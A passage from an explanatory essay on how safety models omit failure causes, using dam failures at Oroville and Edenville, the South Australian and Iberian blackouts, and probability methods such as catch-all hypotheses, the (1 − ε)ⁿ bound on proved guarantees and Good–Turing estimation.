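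Investigators disagree about how Oroville's spillway floor broke. The Independent Forensic Team thinks water forced its way through cracks and joints and lifted the slab. Hendron, Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *FERC After Action Panel Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes*, consider it equally plausible that decades of slow erosion first let the slab sink, so that the fast water struck an exposed edge and pushed underneath. Both explanations start from cracks and soft ground that the project's files described. Oroville's reviewers therefore needed to read their own records more critically, while Edenville's reviewers also needed knowledge from another field.

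The definition of failure was another obstacle. In its 2020 slides, FERC still counted only an uncontrolled release of water as a failure, and excluded the operation of an emergency spillway, so a ruined spillway did not count if the dam still held its lake. Like the railway-crossing model that could not forbid a collision with a car, this definition left out harm that people cared about.

### What a judged list can show

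Neither dam's list included error bands. FERC says that a failure mode analysis sorts dangers only very coarsely, and that ranking them requires a separate risk analysis. We can therefore check whether a list included the event and how the team classified it, but not by what factor the team was wrong. The category "ruled out" comes closest to a number, because in practice it means a probability of zero. France and colleagues think teams should rarely use it, and suspect that they often do because of overconfidence.

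The two accidents also don't show how often such lists are wrong. Many dams with similar lists have not failed, and a list can have serious gaps for decades if no flood exposes them.

### New federal rules

After Oroville, FERC revised its rules for independent inspections in *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022), the first substantial revision since 1981. According to Hydro Leader, a team must now review the whole dam every ten years, including its earlier analyses, and estimate risks at least partly in numbers. A lighter inspection is required in between. The new guidelines also widen the definition of failure to include parts that do not work as intended and cause harm, such as the Oroville spillways.

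The fresh look at earlier analyses is meant to catch mistakes like the one reviewers made with Edenville's 1991 calculation. It helps less with missing failure mechanisms, because identifying those still depends on what the participants know. France and colleagues recommend that engineers consider static liquefaction at any water dam with loose sand that is or could become saturated, but water-dam engineers still had to develop a procedure for judging the danger.

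State agencies regulate more than 90 per cent of US dams, and most do not require comprehensive reviews. Edenville had been under state regulation since 2018, so the new federal rules would not have applied to it.

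## South Australia in 2016, Spain and Portugal in 2025, and plant that did not behave as modelled

Dam reviewers have to think of each way a dam might fail. Grid operators avoid much of that work by requiring the grid to keep running after the sudden loss of any single element, whatever the cause. They check this with computer models of the grid and its power stations. In the blackouts that hit South Australia in 2016 and mainland Spain and Portugal in 2025, much of the trouble came from equipment that reacted to a disturbance differently than the operators had assumed.

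### The N-1 rule

The *N-1 rule* requires a grid with N elements to work with N − 1. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid of eastern and south-eastern Australia, explains its version in *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). Losing one element, such as a generating unit or a transmission line, must not push the system outside its limits. After a failure, AEMO aims to rearrange the grid within 30 minutes so that it could survive another.

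An operator tests a grid against the rule by loading the grid's present state into a simulation. The software removes one element, calculates whether the new power flows and voltages stay within limits, then restores that element and removes the next. EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, notes that control-room tools typically repeat these checks automatically, for example every five or ten minutes. In the first seconds after a fault, the outcome also depends on how each generator's automatic controls react, so the simulation must also model those controls.

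Suppose a city draws 900 MW over three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW. With all three in service, each carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each, 50 MW over their limit. The grid therefore fails the test even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The operator can pass it by starting a 100 MW power station in the city, which cuts the flow over the lines to 800 MW. If one line then fails, the other two carry 400 MW each.

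The rule is a worst-case test that doesn't use probabilities, and operators choose it partly for practical reasons. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to test but 499,500 pairs, and preparing for all the pairs would mean paying for much more spare capacity. AEMO normally treats the loss of several elements at once as "non-credible". It can reclassify the loss as credible when conditions raise the risk, such as a bushfire crossing a route that holds several lines, and then limits power flows accordingly.

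This approach has an advantage over a list of failure mechanisms. A grid that can survive the loss of a line can survive it whether the cause is lightning, sabotage or something nobody has thought of. The rule therefore covers unforeseen causes that disable only one element. But the simulation must also predict how everything still connected will respond, and the rule includes no allowance for errors in that prediction.

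### South Australia, 28 September 2016

On the morning of the blackout, AEMO was using a storm forecast that gave gusts of up to 120 kilometres per hour and did not include tornadoes. Grids in the region had usually survived such gusts without major incidents. AEMO followed the N-1 rule and ran the grid so that the link to neighbouring Victoria would stay stable if South Australia lost 260 MW of generation, the output of the largest group of wind farms that shared a single line.

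Just before the blackout, the state was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas plants 330 MW and imports from Victoria 613 MW. Tornadoes with winds of 190 to 260 kilometres per hour then brought down three transmission lines, some of them about 170 kilometres apart.

When a line short-circuits, the voltage nearby drops until circuit breakers disconnect the line. The breakers took about a tenth of a second each time. AEMO counted five faults and six voltage dips. The sixth dip happened because equipment tried to reconnect a damaged line. The percentages below are for Davenport, a substation in the north of the state.

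| Time | Fault | Voltage at Davenport |
|---|---|---|
| 16:16:46 | Local line in Adelaide | 85% of normal |
| 16:17:33 | Brinkworth–Templers West line | 60% |
| 16:17:59 | Davenport–Belalie line | 40% |
| 16:18:08 | Davenport–Belalie line again | 40% |
| 16:18:13 | Davenport–Mt Lock line | 40% |
| 16:18:14 | Failed attempt to reconnect the same line | 40% |

Wind turbines have a control mode called low-voltage ride-through, which keeps them connected during a voltage dip and restores their output afterwards. The mode worked in every dip, but the software in many turbines also counted how often it switched on, and stopped or disconnected the turbine once the count passed a limit.

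Five of the wind farms had a limit of two dips in two minutes. Most of their turbines did not register the mild first dip, so they counted their third at 16:18:08, and those farms lost about 200 MW over the next few seconds. The Hornsdale and Snowtown farms had a limit of five dips, and most of their turbines stopped at about 16:18:15. The Mt Millar farm had no dip counter, but its turbines cut their output to zero during each deep dip and recovered slowly. Hornsdale, Snowtown and Mt Millar together lost about 260 MW.

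In total, the state lost 456 MW of generation in under seven seconds. More power flowed in over the link from Victoria to replace it, until South Australia's generators could no longer keep in step with Victoria's. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farms dropped out, an automatic device disconnected the link, which was carrying around 900 MW, or half of the state's demand. Automatic load shedding should have cut off enough customers to restore the balance, but the frequency fell too fast for it to work. By 16:18:16, all 850,000 customers had lost power.

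The storm had done more damage than the N-1 rule required the grid to survive, but AEMO found through simulations that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria despite the damaged lines if the wind farms had kept running. This was true even if high winds had then shut down another 200 MW of wind generation. AEMO could not rule out a later blackout from some other cause, but knew of no damage that would have led to one. The grid therefore had enough margin for a storm well outside its planning rule, provided that its turbines behaved as the models predicted.

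### Who knew about the limit

AEMO did not know the counter existed, because none of the wind farm models it had received included one. Those models described ride-through in terms of how deep a dip was and how long it lasted. One type of turbine, for instance, could stay connected for 0.3 seconds at 5 per cent of normal voltage. Every dip that day was within the turbines' capability by that measure, so a simulation would have predicted the same response to the sixth dip as to the first.

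AEMO's checks before connecting a wind farm could not have revealed the difference. Its engineers generally simulated the most severe faults, with the lowest voltages and the longest delays before the breakers opened. Engineers rarely cause a real fault to test a whole wind farm, because that endangers the grid. Instead, they monitor how the farm responds to faults that happen by chance. Nobody had reported trouble with repeated dips, and AEMO knew of no case abroad.

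The manufacturers did know about the setting. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd* (2022) records that the turbine supplier Suzlon had designed and applied it at four wind farms near Hallett. AGL, the energy company that owned the farms, did not know about the counter until after the blackout. The same court's *Australian Energy Regulator v Snowtown Wind Farm Stage 2 Pty Ltd* (2020) records that Siemens had determined the settings at Snowtown, and that the owner learned only afterwards that nobody had approved them. The manufacturers had a sound reason for a limit, because repeated dips strain the drive train and heat the resistors that absorb surplus energy.

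The owners needed written approval for these settings from the transmission company and from AEMO, and did not have it. AGL's subsidiaries paid A$3.5 million in penalties and Snowtown's owner paid A$1 million. It is less clear that the turbines should have survived more dips. In 2017 AGL said its wind farms had performed as designed and to their agreed standards, and the court later accepted that no rule or agreement explicitly set the number of dips Hallett had to survive. But the Snowtown judgment describes that farm's limit as lower than its standards required.

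The court cases did not settle what caused the blackout. Snowtown's owner admitted the missing approval but not that it led to the shutdown. RenewEconomy's *AER settles legal action against Neoen and PacHydro over SA blackout* reports that the regulator, AER, effectively withdrew its claim that two other owners' breaches had contributed when it settled with them. AEMO's simulations are better evidence of the cause because they compare what happened with what would have happened if the turbines had kept running. AER's *Fact sheet* lists five rules that AEMO had not followed, including one on keeping itself informed of abnormal conditions, but finds that AEMO had met its core duties for grid security.

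The turbine models had no variable for the counter, so they did not track how many dips a turbine had just been through, much as the railway-crossing model did not track wear in the barrier's motor. AEMO's simulations of the whole grid could represent several wind farms losing output together, but a fixed assumption in its planning rule excluded that event unless the farms shared a line.

As a first repair, AEMO began treating the loss of several wind farms as a credible event on 3 October and limited their output accordingly. This didn't require a better turbine model, because the new rule depended on how much power might be lost, not on the cause. If the rule had applied before the storm, it might have protected the grid from the effects of a counter that AEMO didn't know existed. But it would also have meant using less wind power, and AEMO had little reason to accept that without knowing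 about the counter.

The owners then raised the limits, to at least six dips in two minutes at the five farms that had stopped first. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds, and all the turbines running at those farms stayed connected. AEMO thought some or all of them would probably have stopped under the old settings.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

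ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of experts from operators and regulators to investigate the Iberian blackout. The panel's factual report, announced in October in ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), reconstructed the events but left the causes to the final report of March 2026. The accompanying presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high.

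Much of the story depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long transmission line that carries little current supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so it tends to raise the voltage.

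Two oscillations disturbed the grid in the half hour before the blackout. In the first, power and voltage rose and fell about once every 1.6 seconds, mainly within Spain and Portugal. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, the panel traced it to power converters in southern Spain. The second, a pattern engineers already knew well, was a slower swing between distant parts of the European grid, about once every five seconds. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these steps left the Spanish lines more lightly loaded and pushed the voltage up.

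| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
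| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The last disconnection came 27 seconds after the first. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Restoring supply took up to 16 hours in some parts of Spain.

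### Why each disconnection caused the next

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 Mvar while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, and none if it disconnected. When a fall in generation makes the voltage rise, the plant therefore does less to hold it down.

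A plant also has to disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to protect its equipment. Suppose three plants have disconnection thresholds of 435, 437 and 439 kilovolts (kV), and losing any one of them raises the voltage by 3 kV. The voltage is at 434 kV when a disturbance raises it by 1 kV. The first plant disconnects at 435 kV, which raises the voltage to 438 kV. That is above the second plant's threshold, so it disconnects too, and the voltage rises to 441 kV. The third plant then disconnects, and the voltage ends at 444 kV, although the original disturbance was only 1 kV.

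The chain continues as long as each loss raises the voltage past the next threshold. The rounds of feedback in this example do not shrink, unlike those in the illustration of the Texas gas shortage, where each round was a tenth as large as the one before, so the total stayed small.

In practice, losing generation raised the voltage in other ways too. ENTSO-E found that small solar installations also disconnected, so local networks drew more power from the main grid. This left some transmission lines more lightly loaded, and those lines raised the voltage further.

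The grid had little room for such a rise. Spain's upper limit for its 400 kV network was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service.

| Upper limit for the grid | Room below a 435 kV threshold | Room below a 440 kV threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 435 kV, as in Spain | 0 kV | 5 kV |
| 420 kV, as in Portugal | 15 kV | 20 kV |

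The grid could therefore be at the top of the Spanish voltage range, and still within its limits, when some plants were legally allowed to disconnect. Some generators had even less margin because their protection was set below the required level or lacked the delay that would have let a brief voltage rise pass.

The Spanish limit cannot be the whole explanation. Power Magazine reports that by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within Portugal's limit too, and it still rose far enough to start the cascade in less than a minute. Spain therefore also needed equipment that could absorb reactive power quickly. It had large coils called shunt reactors for this purpose, but operators switched them by hand. The operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage dipped, and only about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32.

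Once the cascade had started, the emergency plans could not stop it. Automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as intended, but it acted too late, and the two countries had designed it mainly for a different problem, a shortage of generation.

Official thresholds were also a poor guide to the danger. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a page that reproduces part of the final report, reports that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for 16 seconds, but that European rules for classifying incidents count such a rise as a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Spain therefore had no voltage violation under those rules. The earlier oscillations had not met any of the criteria either.

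### What the Spanish operator had assumed

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, defends the studies it did before the blackout. It says it made the appropriate daily calculations as usual, "always assuming that all groups comply" with their legal obligations. It blames some generators for disconnecting when they should not have, and others for not following the rules on voltage control.

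The generators blame Red Eléctrica. Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025) describes a report that Compass Lexecon, a consultancy, and INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, wrote for the electricity companies' association aelēc. They concluded that Red Eléctrica had arranged too little capacity to absorb reactive power and had managed the grid badly. Renewable energy associations said in a statement that Strategic Energy published that the law did not allow their members' plants to take part in voltage control until Spain changed the rule in June 2025.

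Some independent evidence supports the companies. EPRI found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling power stations for 28 April than for any earlier day in 2025. One of those stations became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. Power Technology reports that the Spanish government's inquiry divided the blame, concluding that the system had too little voltage control and that conventional power stations had failed to provide what they should.

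ENTSO-E's panel did not assign legal responsibility, but its findings give both sides a case. Conventional power stations were supposed to match a reference level of reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, and several large ones fell short. But the rules did not specify how quickly a station had to respond to a change in voltage, and a company that missed the target paid no penalty. It is hard to call a service reliable under those rules, even if every supplier complies.

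The two complaints are also compatible. Suppose an operator needs 1,000 Mvar of absorption and schedules ten power stations that should each provide 120 Mvar, for a planned margin of 200 Mvar. If each provides only three-quarters of its share, the total is 900 Mvar, and the grid is 100 Mvar short. The power stations have delivered less than required, and the operator has left too little margin to cover the shortfall. Either more capacity or better compliance would have prevented the shortage.

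### Reproducing the blackout afterwards

The panel could simulate the event well enough to test some of these explanations. Power Magazine reports that in the simulations, larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the grids of Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

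The inertia result matters because a lack of inertia was a popular early explanation, which many people connected with Spain's reliance on solar power. Red Eléctrica had replied that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. Dalrymple's article of June 2025, which also named other likely causes, appeared months before the panel published its findings. The mistake was understandable, but anyone who had built a new safety model around those early accounts would have started with the wrong variables.

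The reconstruction had gaps. The panel could not explain why some of the small wind and solar plants, which together accounted for 208 MW, had cut their output or disconnected in the first minute. Data from two manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems tended to disconnect as the voltage rose, but grid operators could not observe or control most of them. The panel asked operators to save a shared model of the grid immediately after any future incident, and to agree on data sharing in advance, because legal negotiations could delay an investigation.

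Simulating a blackout afterwards is also easier than predicting it, because investigators can enter the disconnections that recorders captured, whereas a planner has to rely on the settings that plant owners have declared. The panel's results show that standard grid physics can account for the collapse given the right settings, but not that Red Eléctrica's own models could have predicted it the day before.

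### Physics, settings and obligations

The earlier labels describe where an omission sat in a model. For these two blackouts, it also helps to distinguish three kinds of missing fact: physical effects, settings and obligations. A physical effect may be new to science, or at least to the people planning the grid. A setting is a number that somebody chose and could have told the planners. An obligation is something a plant's owner should have done, so a model that assumes it was done may describe the rules correctly but not the plant.

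| Omission | Kind of fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia: turbines count recent dips | Setting, also lacking the required approval | Missing variable |
| South Australia: several wind farms stop together | Result of that setting | Fixed assumption |
| Spain: plants disconnect too early or without delay | Setting, in breach of requirements | Fixed assumption |
| Spain: power stations absorb too little reactive power | Obligation, though a loosely written one | Fixed assumption |
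| Spain: rooftop solar systems disconnect | Setting that operators could not observe | Probably a missing variable |

Several of the Spanish entries are fixed assumptions because Red Eléctrica's studies assumed compliance. A grid model already includes voltages and reactive power, so its users could have entered a lower disconnection threshold or a weaker response without adding a new quantity. Rooftop solar is harder to classify because planners knew it existed but could hardly include the behaviour of individual systems they could not see.

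The blackouts involved little new physics. Engineers have long understood that voltage rises when a grid absorbs less reactive power, and the turbine counters worked as designed. The nearest candidate for new physics is the converter-driven oscillation in southern Spain, but the panel found that the oscillations helped create the conditions for the blackout without directly causing it. A cascade driven by high voltage had not happened on the continent before, which may be why the emergency plans did not account for it. Yet the panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation.

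This affects who could have corrected the models. Reviewers at Edenville needed knowledge from another branch of engineering, whereas AEMO needed a number from a manufacturer in the South Australian case. Better theory, a larger computer or a proof that some controller keeps the grid safe would not have supplied that number.

### The assumption of compliance

Red Eléctrica assumed that generators obey the rules, and Australian law requires AEMO to make the same assumption. According to the Federal Court of Australia, AEMO must assume that every generator meets its agreed standards when it works out the safe limits of the grid, unless it learns otherwise.

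There are good reasons for this assumption. An operator cannot inspect the software in every turbine, and the owner is better placed to do it. If the operator held enough reserve to cover every possible breach, all customers would pay for it, and owners would have less reason to comply. The assumption also makes responsibility clear after an accident, which allowed the regulator to bring its cases against the wind farms.

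On a real grid, however, the assumption is very likely to be false. If a grid has 100 plants and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of complying fully, the chance that all of them comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Usually the breaches will be too few or too minor to matter, and the N-1 rule exists partly to cover a single plant that fails when it shouldn't.

The rule offers much less protection when many plants share a setting. The four Hallett wind farms had 166 turbines of the same model, and 84 of them stopped in response to the same voltage dip. This was a common-cause failure, as when frost disabled both hospital generators, but here the shared cause was a software setting. AEMO now calls this a "type" risk, meaning that a fault in one mass-produced model could disconnect units at many sites at once. It recommended considering a new procedure for such risks, including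 a way to find out about them.

The European panel likewise wants grid operators to verify the protection settings at power plants. It also recommends investigating every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, so engineers can find a wrong setting before it contributes to a larger failure. Such investigations would have been more useful in Spain than in South Australia, where the counters had no effect until several dips came close together.

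A grid operator can have difficulty getting the information even when it knows what to ask. After the 2016 blackout, AEMO asked wind farm owners and turbine manufacturers how many successive dips each type of turbine could survive. When it published its final report six months later, it still had no confirmed figure for three wind farms in South Australia. Two of their operators had not replied, and the third said it could not provide the information.

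## Reserving probability for whatever the model omits

A modeller who suspects that a model omits something, but can't identify it, can still reserve some probability for it. A dam's reviewers might give 99 per cent to the outcomes on their list and keep 1 per cent for anything else. This expresses the model's incompleteness as a number. It is hard to choose that number and to say what harm it represents.

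### An extra line on the list of scenarios

Critics had complained that the 1975 reactor study was incomplete, and Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed a remedy in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They then add a scenario called "other" to the N scenarios on the list. This is a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that covers every scenario not already listed and has its own probability.

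The extra line, an "other" category, makes the list complete by definition. Kaplan and Garrick defend this apparent trick because it turns an emotional argument into a question about evidence. Analysts always have some evidence, since they know that nothing in the category has happened yet, or they would have listed it. They can then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to give the category a probability like any other.

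How much this evidence changes the probabilities depends on the accident rates being compared. Suppose analysts think that unlisted accidents happen either once in 100 reactor-years or once in 10,000, with equal probability. The chance of 300 reactor-years without such an accident is about 5 per cent at the higher rate and 97 per cent at the lower one, so that record reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. Reactor regulators care about lower rates. If the choice is between once in 2,000 reactor-years and once in 20,000, the same record reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50 per cent to 47 per cent.

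The evidence also undercounts surprises. After each one, analysts move the new scenario from "other" to the main list, and the count for "other" goes back to zero. An industry that had a completely new kind of accident every ten years would therefore always have no accidents counted under "other". A fair count would include every accident of a kind that was not on the list when it happened.

Kaplan and Garrick also defend incomplete analyses of reactors by pointing out that analyses of the alternatives are incomplete too. That is true, but the analysis of a new type of reactor may omit more, because engineers have seen many more ways for a gas turbine to fail.

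Thirty-seven years later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the outstanding criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He attributed much of it to choice, because analysts know how to do fuller studies but regulations don't require them. His examples of what gets left out include several reactors in trouble at once and damage to the roads and communications that rescuers need. Because analysts can name these omissions, they can model them instead of relying on a catch-all, which is for omissions they can't name.

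### What "something else" predicts

Philosophers of science met the same problem when they tried to describe how evidence supports theories. The "catchall hypothesis" covers every theory that nobody has invented yet, and Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits the name to Abner Shimony. To apply Bayes' theorem to a hypothesis, a scientist needs its probability before the evidence came in and its *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. A definite hypothesis supplies a likelihood, but the catchall includes some theories that would make the evidence certain and others that would make it impossible. Salmon calls its likelihood intractable because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

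Suppose the dam's reviewers reserve 1 per cent for "something else". A pressure gauge then gives a reading that has a probability of only one in a thousand under the hypotheses on their list. What they should now believe depends on a number they have no way to find:

| Probability of the reading under "something else" | Revised probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1% |
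| 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |

The odd reading is a reason to distrust the list, but the strength of that reason comes entirely from the row the reviewers choose.

In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), statisticians argued over reserving probability for unlisted hypotheses. Leonard Savage held that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", provided they can honestly call it improbable. George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley said that the prior probability of other hypotheses might be ε, the usual symbol for a small quantity. Barnard answered that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

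Lindley's defence was that all probabilities are conditional. A Bayesian result compares the hypotheses suggested so far, and statisticians can add new ones as people think of them. Salmon similarly compares two theories by the ratio of their probabilities, so the catch-all cancels out. This works well for a scientist choosing between theories, but a regulator needs to know the absolute probability of a disaster, which a ratio between two listed accidents doesn't provide.

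The catch-all also leaves the third part of the triplet, the consequence, unspecified. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, points out that standard decision theory needs a value for every action under every possible event, including the event that something unforeseen happens. He gives similar values to similar events, and shows that this amounts to dropping the unforeseen events and attaching probabilities to groups of foreseen ones. The method seems reasonable for an unlisted storm that resembles the listed storms, but it helps little with a condition unlike anything on the list.

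Even a well-chosen reserve gives engineers little practical direction. If Edenville's reviewers had kept 1 per cent for "something else", they still wouldn't have known which slope to strengthen. The reserve could only have given them a reason to spend more on protection that works against many causes.

### A chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues build the reserve into the guarantee itself. They suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the safety requirement covers n steps. If a verifier proves that a policy meets the requirement according to the model, the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least:

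(1 − ε)ⁿ

A proof of perfect safety inside the model applies to the world only as long as the model is right. If the chance that the model is right at each step is at least 1 − ε, the chance that it is right for all n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the proof therefore guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of safety in the world. The actual chance may be higher, because the model can be wrong without anyone being harmed.

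For a controller that acts once a minute, 1,000 steps take about 17 hours and a year has 525,600 steps:

| Chance of error per step | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 59% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.95% |

To keep the yearly risk below one in a million by this formula, ε would have to be about two in a trillion.

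In the formula, ε must be the chance of an error at a given step when no error has occurred before. Suppose a model leaves out a flood that is certain to arrive on exactly one of the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. The chance of an error on any particular day is 0.001, but the chance that the model stays right for all 1,000 days is zero, not the 37 per cent that the formula would give with ε set to 0.001. Suppose instead that there is one chance in a thousand that the model lacks a variable which matters every day. The daily chance of error is again 0.001, but the model has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying right throughout. The same daily chance of error is therefore compatible with almost any chance of staying right throughout, depending on how the errors are related, just as the hospital's risk of losing both generators depended on how their failures were related.

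Many omissions fall between these extremes, like the dip counters in South Australia's wind turbines, which were always present but rarely mattered. For these, a modeller needs to estimate both the chance that the flaw exists and the chance that conditions expose it, which a single error rate per step doesn't separate.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a report on a catastrophic risk gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

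P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the proof is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, of which about 10 in a million comes from the possibility that the proof is wrong.

A better proof would hardly reduce the total risk. Lowering the proved risk a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would still leave the total at about 10 in a million. Protection that works whatever has gone wrong would reduce it much more. If a containment building or a spare power supply on high ground cut the risk if the argument is wrong from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the total would drop to about 1.1 in a million.

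Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three parts: the scientific theory, the model built on it, and the calculation. Software that checks proofs can remove nearly all errors in the calculation, which they think could occur about once in a thousand simple steps, but it does not catch flaws in the theory or the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.

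Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this estimate as a lower limit because many flawed papers are never retracted. Applying the figure to a world model assumes that a safety case resembles an ordinary biomedical paper. The people who write a safety case may check it more carefully, but they may also want a particular answer.

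Their main example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far more than two in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the analysis. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe the Earth's destruction.

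Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower an ordinary probability as easily as raise it. When the estimate is one in a billion, however, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the total up. Even so, a mistake in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger was real. After Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the Brookhaven case, their limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

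The weakest term is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. If the argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the risk of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They admit that almost nobody has any idea what that risk is. This is the same gap as the catch-all's missing consequence, but their formula separates the risk from the chance of error, so people can debate each on its own.

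### Counting the causes that occurred once

To use any of these formulas, a modeller still needs a value for the chance of error, and past surprises are a natural source for one.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. In *Good–Turing estimation*, which Good published in 1953, this chance is the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. Suppose a power grid has had 40 serious outages, and six of them had causes that each occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next outage will have a new cause is 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent.

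This works because the record shows how often an outage's cause would have been new to someone who knew about the other 39 outages. If one of the 40 is removed, its cause is absent from the rest only if it occurred just once. Removing each outage in turn gives a new cause six times.

Unlike the count for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, this figure doesn't return to zero each time analysts update the list. Analysts can also use it to estimate ε. If the 40 outages happened over 20 years, outages with new causes should occur 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 times a year, or with a probability of about 6 in ten million each minute. With that value, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula gives a 74 per cent chance of a year without an outage from a new cause.

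The estimate depends on how finely investigators sort the causes. If they group ice, wind and lightning as "weather", the six single causes might shrink to two and the estimate to 5 per cent. If they record enough detail, every outage is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. Severe accidents are also too rare to give a stable estimate. Three disasters with three different causes would again give 100 per cent. Statisticians can replace the single figure with an interval, which at least shows how uncertain an estimate from a short record is. People study Fukushima, Texas and Edenville because they were surprising, so the method cannot be applied to them as a group.

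Good–Turing estimation assumes that future events come from the same mix of causes as past ones. A new technology or a changing climate breaks that assumption, and the AI system being assessed for safety might too. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise readers to assume that conditions will shift. The method also estimates only how often a new cause will appear, not how much damage it will do.

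### Measuring how far past estimates missed

Old error bars can also be checked against later measurements. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this for physical constants such as the speed of light. They counted a surprise whenever a better measurement fell outside the range that should have contained it 98 per cent of the time. Surprises were much more common than the expected 2 per cent, even though expert physicists had set the error bars and the quantities were well defined.

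Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records like these to derive a correction. He paired old and new values of the same quantity and divided their difference by the standard deviation the old source had stated, which measures the typical size of an error. For instance, the electron mass accepted in 1961 was 3.3 standard deviations from the value accepted in 1990.

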